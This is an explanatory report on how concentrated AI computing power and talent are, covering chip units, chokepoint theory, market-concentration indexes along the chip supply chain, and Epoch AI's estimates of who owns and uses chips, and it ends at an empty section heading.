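# Tracking Concentrations of AI Talent and Computing Power

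## Why chips and researchers are watched as sources of power

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on specialised computer chips and on researchers who can turn chips and data into working systems, and both are scarce. AI chips are processors built or adapted for the arithmetic behind modern AI, such as Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. A single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry and produces many of the available estimates. Governments and analysts try to track both chips and researchers because whoever holds a large share of either has some say over which AI systems get built, when and by whom.

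### What the chips do, and the units

A modern AI model is an artificial neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Producing and running a network takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, much of which a chip can do in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first made for drawing images, suit this work, and researchers began using them for neural networks around 2010 to 2012. The computing capacity these chips supply is usually called "compute".

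Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, a program feeds the network vast quantities of data and adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs improve. In inference, the finished model answers users' questions or carries out customers' tasks. One training run needs far more computation than one answer, but a popular model gives a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) concluded that most AI compute went to inference, based on figures from Google, Amazon and Nvidia that date from around 2021 and cover uses like web search and voice assistants. The balance looks different for a company at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at roughly half inference and half research and development, with a larger share for research and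 development in 2024. Most of the 2024 research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a shortage of chips also limits how many ideas a research team can try.

The computation behind a model is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP requires a hundred million billion billion of these calculations. Sastry and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Most of this growth came from developers buying more chips, as the chips themselves improved more slowly.

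FLOP is a total, like the distance a car has travelled, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. To calculate the total from the speed, one needs to know how long the chips ran and how busy they were. A cluster rated at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In practice it would take longer, because real clusters run below their rated speed.

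Chips also differ from one another, so a bare count of them means little. Analysts therefore convert each type into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* sets out the method. Take the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divide by the same figure for the H100, and multiply by the number of chips. (Eight-bit numbers are a compact format that the major laboratories now use widely.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100. One million TPUv7s therefore come to

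1,000,000 × 2.3 = 2.3 million H100e,

and a buyer who wanted to match a million H100s would need only about 435,000 of the Google chips.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the H100e is limited by its reliance on chips' specifications on paper. It ignores memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, both of which are particularly important for inference. According to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference, meaning the running of models that carry out tasks for a user, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The H100e is therefore a reasonable measure of how much hardware someone has, but a poorer guide to how many AI agents that hardware can run.

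### Four senses of "concentration"

The claim that a few hands hold most of the world's AI compute can mean at least four things: that a few companies make the chips, that a few own them, that a few use them, or that a few governments have legal authority over them. These do not always go together. In a typical case, the American company Nvidia designs a chip and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. Microsoft buys the chip and installs it in a data centre, and OpenAI rents it. The country where the data centre stands, the owner's home country and the designer's home country can each claim some legal authority over the chip.

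The difference between owning chips and using them matters most at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs own enormous numbers of chips, but the AI laboratories get only part of that capacity. SpaceX, which develops its own models, also rents capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. A list of chip owners would almost entirely leave out Anthropic, though by Epoch AI's median estimates it was the third-largest user among five leading developers at the end of 2025.

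The location of chips is also a poor guide to who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) places about three-quarters of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its database in the United States, but notes that many of these machines are open to remote customers through the cloud. A start-up in a country without a large data centre can train a model on chips overseas, but it cannot choose the law that governs them. Sastry and colleagues list espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference as possible results of relying on data centres that foreigners own or host. That worry drives much of the talk of "sovereign" compute in Europe, a phrase that sometimes means chips on national soil and sometimes chips that a national company also owns.

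How concentrated AI looks depends on which layer of the industry one examines, so people who disagree about it may be looking at different layers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard index of market shares, to each layer. The paper finds that the use of frontier models is spread over a dozen providers, while a single company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

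### Chokepoints and what they give their holders

Concentrated control of a resource becomes power over others when they cannot get it elsewhere. A chokepoint is a step or input that many depend on, few control and none can quickly replace. *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), is the most influential account of how states exploit chokepoints. It describes how, as an economic network grows, newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a state with authority over a hub can use it for two other purposes.

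In what Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, the state cuts an adversary off from the hub or penalises those who let the adversary in. In the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a central observer could see every inmate, the state leaves the hub open and collects information from what passes through it. Britain had this advantage before the First World War. Much of the world's trade, finance and insurance ran through London, so British planners could see where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them.

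To achieve either effect, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to use the hub this way. Farrell and Newman compare financial messaging with the internet. Financial messaging runs mainly through the SWIFT network, and the United States and its allies could both read the traffic and expel members, so long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could oblige American hub companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions through which to demand that they shut other countries out.

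Both effects carry over to AI chips. Export controls, which bar the sale of advanced chips to certain buyers, are an example of the chokepoint effect. They depend on cooperation among the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan, which have jurisdiction over the hubs. Most proposals for monitoring AI rely on the panopticon effect. A cloud company already records which chips each customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network traffic they use, because it needs those records for billing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such records as the most immediately available means of monitoring, though they don't cover chips that developers run on their own premises.

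The parallel with banking is not exact, because payment messages pass through SWIFT every time a bank sends one, whereas a chip passes through the factory only once. TSMC and Nvidia are well placed to refuse a sale, but after delivery they have no routine view of what the buyer computes. The owner of the data centre can observe the chips for as long as they run. The companies best able to restrict access are therefore different from those best able to monitor use, and they are often in different countries.

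A chokepoint requires more than a large market share. *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), an essay on economic statecraft, lists three conditions: one country or a close alliance must dominate the market, buyers must have no substitute in the short term, and the dominant side must be able to inflict far more pain than it suffers. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China. Shortages followed when China curbed exports, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, which ended China's leverage. Nobody can set up production of leading-edge chips in a year. The essay counts American controls on AI chips as a genuine chokepoint, with Nvidia holding more than 85 per cent of the market. It adds that each use of a chokepoint gives the target a reason to build a way around it.

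### The properties of compute, and of people

Building an AI model takes chips, data, algorithms (the methods and code for training it) and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues make the standard case for starting with the chips when supervising AI, based on four properties of computing power.

Compute is detectable because large AI systems need a lot of power and space. In 2024 an AI supercomputer could contain 20,000 H100s. Nvidia's eight-chip systems draw 10.2 kilowatts each, so the chips and their servers would need over 25 megawatts before any cooling. Such sites need planning permission, a grid connection and a building the size of several football fields. Compute is also excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip that one customer is using is unavailable to others. An algorithm, by contrast, spreads easily once published, as the American government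 learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Compute is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with very few firms at several essential steps.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that these are matters of degree, and the case for compute is best read as a claim about present conditions. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Finding the building does not reveal which model is running in it, or whether the work is AI at all. Detection gets harder if developers learn to train across many scattered sites, and chip counts become a poorer measure of ability if better algorithms need fewer chips. The supply chain could change too. Ansari argues that controls built into the hardware are practical only while manufacturing is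 concentrated, and that this period is already ending while the most useful controls still need years of development.

Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same four properties. The ratings are their judgements and not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
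| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Researchers rank second to compute on detectability. Many leave public traces, such as papers and job histories, although frontier developers now publish much less about their methods than they once did. Researchers' middling rating on excludability covers both their working time and their knowledge. Their working time is exclusive in much the way a chip's is, because an employer can decline to hire someone, a government can refuse a visa, and a person can hold only so many jobs at once. Their knowledge is not exclusive, because an engineer who resigns takes years of experience along and can teach it to new colleagues without losing any of it.

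Talent does worst on quantifiability. Nobody has devised a standard unit for researchers like the H100e for chips. Citation counts and similar scores vary between fields, favour older scientists, and miss work that companies keep secret. Yet the unmeasured differences in talent can be large. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with about as much data and compute as had been available before. The supply of researchers is only moderately concentrated, and it is tied to the supply of chips. Sastry and colleagues name industry's far greater computing power as one reason many professors have left universities for companies, which leaves fewer people to train the next generation.

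Researchers, unlike chips, also have rights and interests. A state may register, tax, inspect or seize chips, but privacy and the freedoms of thought and association rightly limit what it may do to steer people, which leaves it mostly with education, research funding and visas. Researchers can refuse work too, as when Google employees protested against Project Maven, a military contract, until the company withdrew from it. Even a complete register of AI researchers would therefore give a government much less control than a complete register of chips.

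Some who study AI policy argue that regulators can feasibly monitor the industry because it has so few chip makers, large data centres and leading developers. Others fear that the few who hold the chips and employ the researchers, or a government that takes control of both, could become too powerful for anyone to oversee.

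## How concentrated the chip supply chain is

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To calculate it, take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup>

A market with a single seller scores 100<sup>2</sup> = 10,000, and one with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms. A firm with 40 per cent of sales adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 per cent each add 400 between them. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so a market with an index of 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four equal firms.

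American antitrust agencies use the index to screen mergers. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, they treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and presume that a merger there is unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points, though the companies can rebut the presumption. The 1,800 threshold falls between the scores for six equal firms (1,667) and five (2,000). The agencies adopted it in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023. According to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, both agencies confirmed in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remain in effect, after speculation that the new administration would drop them. The threshold is a rule of thumb for mergers and was not designed to identify chokepoints.

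High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes a convenient example, because only three companies sell it. HBM is fast memory that sits in stacks beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, gives SK Hynix 57 per cent of the market in the last quarter of 2025, Samsung 22 and Micron 21. The index is therefore

57<sup>2</sup> + 22<sup>2</sup> + 21<sup>2</sup> = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174,

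and 10,000 ÷ 4,174 comes to about 2.4 equal firms. By the second quarter of 2026 SK Hynix had slipped to 50 per cent and Samsung had climbed to 33, which brings the index down to about 3,900.

### From models back to minerals

Akimitsu uses this scale for most of the steps behind an AI system, with figures as of July 2026. The last column below gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce each index.

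| Step | What it provides | Who leads | HHI | Equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | Answers from frontier models | Largest provider, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | Computing capacity for rent | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, 63% together | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design tools | Software for laying out chips | Three firms, 74% together | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Fast memory beside the processor | SK Hynix, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
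| Advanced packaging | Assembly of processor and memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | A metal for certain semiconductors | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Engineers first lay out a chip with design software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. A factory then prints the circuits onto a silicon wafer. For the most advanced chips, it needs ASML's machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet light because its short wavelength allows very fine patterns. In the last step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and its memory close together on a shared base so that data can pass between them quickly. A shortage of packaging capacity can therefore delay AI chips even when there are plenty of finished processors.

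For some steps, Akimitsu has only the leaders' combined share. One firm sells about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, and that share alone contributes almost 7,400 points. Taiwan makes 92 per cent of leading-edge processors, a figure from a 2021 study. Akimitsu also describes two other steps as near-chokepoints: silicon wafers, where five firms hold 90 per cent of the market, and chip-making equipment, where five hold 70 per cent. The evidence for these two is weaker. If the five wafer makers were equal in size, they would contribute only 1,620 points, and five equal equipment makers would contribute 980. But the equipment category covers many machines that cannot replace one another, including ASML's, so it can have a moderate score even if one firm has a monopoly on a type of machine.

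Electricity does not fit the scale, because a shortage can hold back the whole industry even though no seller dominates the market. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008.

Minerals are at the far end of the chain, and their holders in Akimitsu's figures are countries. Gallium is the extreme case. Outside China, only Japan and Russia still produce it in primary, low-purity form, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026). Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped between 2013 and 2016, when, by Akimitsu's account, cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. Refineries elsewhere could recover gallium from material they already process, since it occurs in trace amounts in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, so geology did not make this concentration inevitable.

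Graphite, used in grid storage batteries, shows the same pattern. China has 32 per cent of the world's reserves but does 93 per cent of the processing. The index rises from 1,833 for reserves to 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. Akimitsu concludes that governments could slowly reduce this kind of concentration by supporting new refineries. Private investors have good reason to hold back because the dominant producer can cut its prices until a newcomer fails. Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea.

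Gallium's role in the AI supply chain is less direct than the table suggests, because AI processors are silicon chips. About 79 per cent of the gallium that American industry consumes is in wafers of gallium arsenide, gallium nitride and gallium phosphide, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Gallium Statistics and Information*. These semiconductors are suited to parts such as lasers. A gallium shortage would probably affect a data centre first through the components around its processors.

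### Dispersed by firm, concentrated by country

The model layer looks competitive when measured by company. Akimitsu's concentration index for developers, based on how many frontier models each released, was around 490 in 2025, equivalent to about twenty developers of equal size. When Akimitsu groups the same models by the developer's nationality, the index is much higher and rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026.

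Part of the gap arises because grouping firms by country can raise the index but never lower it. Ten firms with 5 per cent each contribute 250 points, but if all ten are American and are counted as a single holder with 50 per cent, they contribute 2,500. The 2026 figure is also provisional, as it rests on 23 models released up to July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would produce exactly 5,539, and moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the index by about 340 points. The 2025 data are firmer, as they cover 164 frontier models. Chinese organisations released 79 of these and American ones 68, which gives an index of about 4,040.

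Measured concentration in usage also depends heavily on how models are grouped. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 per cent of the activity on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, and American developers' models handled about 33 per cent. Those two shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of roughly 5,450, compared with 1,149 when activity on the same platform is grouped by provider.

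Whether to measure concentration by firm or by country should depend on the question. The index by firm is the right one for consumer choice, because a customer who dislikes one American developer's prices can go to another. But the American government has authority over all of these developers, so a foreign government worried about being cut off has reason to prefer the index by country.

This also complicates Akimitsu's main finding that concentration rises steadily from models back to raw materials, because the scores count firms at the model end and countries at the raw-material end. If every step is counted by home country, South Korea's two memory makers become one holder with 79 per cent, and HBM scores about 6,700. The three big American clouds together contribute at least 3,800 to the cloud score. The early steps of production are still the most concentrated, but every step in the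 table scores above 1,800.

### Price and supply

The textbook worry about a monopolist is overcharging. For the minerals in AI hardware, Akimitsu argues that the greater danger is not getting the material at all. The reasoning starts from the input's share of a product's cost. Suppose each unit of the product costs C to make and needs a quantity x of the input at price p. The cost share is then

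θ = px / C,

and when the price of the input rises by 1 per cent, the cost of the product rises by about θ per cent. Suppose that an electronic part costs $30,000 to make and contains $30 worth of gallium, a cost share of a tenth of 1 per cent. (These numbers are only an illustration.) If the price of gallium doubles, the part costs $30 more. Even a tenfold rise adds just $270, less than 1 per cent, and the manufacturer would pay it without much complaint. If there is no gallium to be had, and nothing can replace it, the manufacturer cannot make the part at any price.

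China began requiring export licences for gallium in August 2023. The price inside China rose 75 per cent, from $240 per kilogram in June 2023 to $420 by October 2024, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2025). This increase hardly matters for a product in which gallium is a tiny share of the cost. Buyers outside China also had trouble rebuilding their stocks, which was a more serious effect.

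By this argument, political decisions and disasters threaten supply more than companies' commercial interests do. A company that sells a cheap but essential input loses revenue when it refuses to sell, so it rarely has a commercial reason to refuse. A government may accept that loss for political ends, and an earthquake or factory fire can also stop supply. This is also why Akimitsu expects little from antitrust law here, since an American merger review cannot reopen a refinery abroad or create a second ASML.

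Some parts of the chain, however, do account for a large share of cost. Electricity is the largest operating cost of running a model, although it is a small part of the total once the hardware is included. Memory is a clearer example. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports Counterpoint's figures for DRAM, the family of memory chips that includes HBM. In the third quarter of 2026, worldwide DRAM revenue was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, while shipments measured in bits grew by only about 4 per cent. Nearly all of the increase came from higher prices. Counterpoint's analyst also observed that customers had stopped competing over price and were competing to secure supply. Memory buyers therefore face both high costs and limited supply, and most of the new factories will not open until 2028.

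### What a high score does and does not mean

Memory also provides a test of whether the index predicts market power, meaning the ability to keep prices high. Based on Counterpoint Research's market shares, the index for all DRAM fell from about 3,110 in the second quarter of 2025 to about 2,750 a year later, as the Chinese maker CXMT's share grew from 4 to 10 per cent. DRAM revenue rose by 385 per cent over the same period, despite the fall in concentration, because demand exceeded what the factories could produce.

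HBM is a more concentrated market than conventional DRAM, but its prices in the second quarter of 2026 were lower than a year earlier, while conventional DRAM prices surged from the previous quarter, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. The existing generation of HBM had become cheaper and the next was late. Counterpoint expected HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027, so the lower prices may not last. Akimitsu concedes that a large market share may not bring pricing power if rivals can enter easily or the buyer is also powerful.

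The score also depends on how the market is defined. HBM scores about 3,900 on its own, while DRAM as a whole, including HBM, scores 2,750 in the same quarter. ASML scores 10,000 because Akimitsu defines the market as extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only ASML makes. The figure would fall if the market included older kinds of lithography machine, which Nikon and Canon also sell. Akimitsu argues that a market should include only products that can substitute for one another. On that basis, the extreme-ultraviolet market seems right for the most advanced chips, but it is too narrow for a buyer who could use an older chip.

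Akimitsu's figures for cloud and models are the least reliable. The cloud index measures revenue, which is a poor proxy for installed chips because cloud customers also pay for storage and ordinary business software, and because revenue excludes the chips that companies like Meta keep for their own use. The squares of the 29, 20 and 13 per cent shares in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) add up to 1,410, so the index effectively treats every other provider as negligible. That is reasonable, since CoreWeave, which had reached the top ten by the end of 2025, had quarterly revenue of just over $1.5 billion, a little more than 1 per cent of the market reported in TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. The cloud figure is already out of date, though. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports that the three leaders' combined share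 reached 67 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, which would give an index of about 1,500 if split equally and more if split any other way.

The figure for model usage comes only from OpenRouter data for one day in July. It excludes people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly and businesses that buy directly from model developers. OpenRouter's users presumably like to switch between models, so the figure probably makes the market look less concentrated than it is. The evidence that model use is unconcentrated is therefore much weaker than the evidence that one company makes the lithography machines.

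### Counting business ties instead

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different HHI for AI compute and hardware, 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 540 on the scale used here. That would make the hardware business as concentrated as a market of about 18 equal firms, and well under half as concentrated as Akimitsu's cloud layer.

Cen and colleagues instead measured each company's share of established business ties, such as partnerships, investments and supply deals. Starting from 36 model developers, they ran a Google search for each month from November 2022 onwards and had a language model extract business relationships from more than 13,000 documents. A relationship counts once for each month in which it appears, whatever it is worth, so a press release about a small pilot project can count as much as an order for billions of dollars' worth of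 chips. Cen and colleagues say that weighting by revenue would probably give a higher figure.

The top of the scale is also lower. Every tie has a company at each end, so a supplier that took part in every deal would hold only half of the total. With many customers, even this monopoly would score around 2,500 rather than 10,000. The 740 companies in the hardware network include buyers as well as sellers, which spreads the shares further.

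Counting ties is especially misleading for chokepoints, because a company can be indispensable to an industry while dealing with only a few customers. In one ranking of hardware companies by their links to other clusters of the network, Nvidia comes first with 165 and AMD second with 48. TSMC, which manufactures chips for both, is eighth with 27, one behind OpenAI. Cen and colleagues reflect the physical supply chain more closely by using SpringRank, a method that accounts for the direction of each supply relationship and places TSMC furthest upstream.

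The map also covers investments and partnerships that market shares miss, and the extraction seems fairly reliable. In a random sample of 50 relationships, the researchers confirmed all five details they checked for 45, found an error in one and could not check the other four. Their evidence on change over time is harder to interpret. The best-connected tenth of companies hold a growing share of the ties, so the researchers conclude that concentration is rising. But the effective number of equal companies has also been rising, which by itself would mean that the network is spreading out.

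Comparisons within the study are safer than comparisons with Akimitsu's figures. Compute and hardware is the most concentrated of the three categories, scoring 0.054 compared with 0.036 for models and 0.026 for data, even though the measure understates hardware's chokepoints.

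## Counting who owns, uses and hosts AI chips

No public register lists the world's AI chips. Nvidia publishes its revenue but seldom the number of chips it has sold, and AI developers often keep their contracts with cloud companies secret. Most figures on who holds computing power therefore come from a chain of estimates by Epoch AI. Epoch divides chip makers' revenue by chip prices to estimate the number sold. It then uses company filings and analysts' reports to help assign the chips to owners, disclosures about electricity and rentals to help assign them to users, and customs records to help assign them to countries. A mistake in the sales figures carries over into the ownership figures. The estimates for users and countries draw partly on separate evidence, so they offer some check on the sales and ownership figures.

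### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales splits Nvidia's quarterly revenue among its chip models, mostly using executives' remarks to investors, and divides each model's portion by an average price. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware and related services was $102.3 billion. Chips of the Hopper generation, the H100 and H200, brought in roughly 80 per cent of this, or about $82 billion, at an average price of about $28,200. A simplified version of the calculation is therefore

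$82 billion ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.9 million chips.

The price is the least certain number in this estimate. Large buyers negotiate discounts, and some of the revenue comes from complete servers, which cost more than the chips inside them. Epoch AI allows for an average Hopper price between $25,000 and $32,000 in 2024, which would mean 2.6 million to 3.3 million chips.

Companies occasionally disclose enough to test such estimates. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. The revenue model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two errors almost cancel out in a plain count of chips, but each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the model's total in H100-equivalents is about 7 per cent too low.

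Google's TPUs need a longer route, because Google does not disclose how many it acquires. It buys them from the chip company Broadcom, which does report revenue from AI chips. That revenue was about $20 billion in 2025. Custom processors accounted for roughly 65 per cent, or $13 billion, and Google probably paid around $12 billion of this. To find the price of each chip, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit. A TPUv7 costs Broadcom around $5,000 to make. If 60 per cent of the selling price is gross profit, Google pays

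$5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $12,500,

close to Epoch AI's median of $12,000. A margin of 50 per cent would lower the price to $10,000 and one of 65 per cent would raise it to about $14,300, so doubt about Broadcom's profits alone has a large effect on the number of TPUs.

The estimates are even less certain for companies that disclose less. In January 2026 Epoch AI put Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, based on the size of two data centres and a guess at their share of the total. Amazon then disclosed that the figure was 1.4 million, and Epoch AI replaced its estimate. The estimates for Huawei combine those of outside analysts, who disagree. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, projected about 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China.

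### From chips to owners

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of this computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 5 million H100 equivalents to Google, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of these come from Google's own TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). The other four companies bought most of their computing power from Nvidia.

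If the four hyperscalers other than Google split their combined 46 per cent share equally, the five companies would contribute about 1,150 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of ownership. An unequal split would contribute more, and smaller owners would add a little. Chip ownership is therefore far less concentrated than chip making, though Google holds several times as much as most large technology companies.

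The main source of error is that sellers do not always know, or disclose, who ends up with a chip. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for somebody else. To trace the chips further, Epoch AI compares companies' capital spending, their statements to investors, analysts' estimates of large purchases and the size of known data centres. It still puts a significant minority of the world's computing power in a category called "Other".

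Ownership can also be hard to define. Outside investors or a property developer may own part of a data centre, and lenders may have a claim on its chips. Epoch AI assigns chips to the company that appears to control them, which suits a study of power over AI but not of the company's assets. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company, even if one customer has booked them all.

Company A could own more Nvidia chips than company B in almost every plausible case, even if the ranges around their estimates overlap. Much of the uncertainty may be about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and a higher total would raise both companies' holdings.

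### From owners to users

Most chip owners rent out part of their capacity, so a different set of estimates is necessary to find out who uses it. Epoch AI covers five developers, counting the compute they use for research, training and inference. These are its figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
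| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its total electrical capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Analysts can convert these figures to H100e if they know roughly which chips the company was using. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so a gigawatt corresponded to about 515,000 H100e in 2023 and about 917,000 in 2025. OpenAI's electrical capacity grew about 9.5-fold over those two years, while its computing power grew about 17-fold.

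Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a second way to estimate OpenAI's total. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and dividing this by plausible rental prices gives a broadly similar answer. Both methods probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including them might raise the total by about a quarter.

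The evidence for Anthropic includes an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, or about 70 per cent of OpenAI's. A competitor's estimate deserves some suspicion, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only a little over 40 per cent of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because it operated mainly from two well-documented sites in Memphis, Tennessee.

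Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are hardest to estimate, because their parent companies do not publish how they divide their chips. Google has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes chips rented to other developers and business customers' use of Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of models. The other half serves both DeepMind and older uses such as recommending videos and advertisements. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for slightly less than half of Google's total. By outside estimates, Meta split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation in mid-2025. It then moved more of them to frontier AI. The error in these estimates is large enough to change the order of the table, and DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI.

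Treating the five developers as the whole market gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of

28.45<sup>2</sup> + 25.84<sup>2</sup> + 19.42<sup>2</sup> + 16.26<sup>2</sup> + 10.04<sup>2</sup> ≈ 2,220,

equivalent to about 4.5 equal users. American antitrust agencies would call such a market highly concentrated. But any market with only five members scores at least 2,000, so most of this result comes from the decision to count five. The figure does show that the five are fairly evenly matched.

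Epoch AI thinks the five probably used less than half of the AI computing power in operation. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If the delay was three months, about 16 million H100e were running, and the five medians, which add up to 6.1 million, made up 38 per cent of that. If the delay was six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five had around half.

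If the world total is 16 million H100e, the five developers contribute only about 325 points to a worldwide index. Their shares of the world total are 38 per cent as large as their shares of the group, and the index squares each share, which reduces their contribution further. The rest of the index depends on how other users divide the remaining 10 million H100e, which nobody has established. Likely users include smaller AI developers, companies that run open-weight models, and operators of recommendation systems like Instagram's. Google and Meta own some of those systems, so an index that counted whole companies would be higher than one that counted only their AI laboratories.

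The frontier developers' share could rise quickly. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI gives an illustration, not a forecast, in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five. To keep quadrupling their compute every year after that, they would need the whole industry to grow faster, and yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion.

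Chips can also change users without changing owners. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* describes a Memphis data centre with about 276,000 H100e. SpaceX owns the chips, but in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of them. If the deal had been in force in December 2025, the median for SpaceXAI would have fallen to about 339,000 H100e and Anthropic's would have risen to about 1.47 million, while the ownership figures would have stayed the same.

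All these totals go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. That is equal to two-fifths of Google's stock at the end of 2025, although not every new TPU goes to Google.

### Which countries the chips are in

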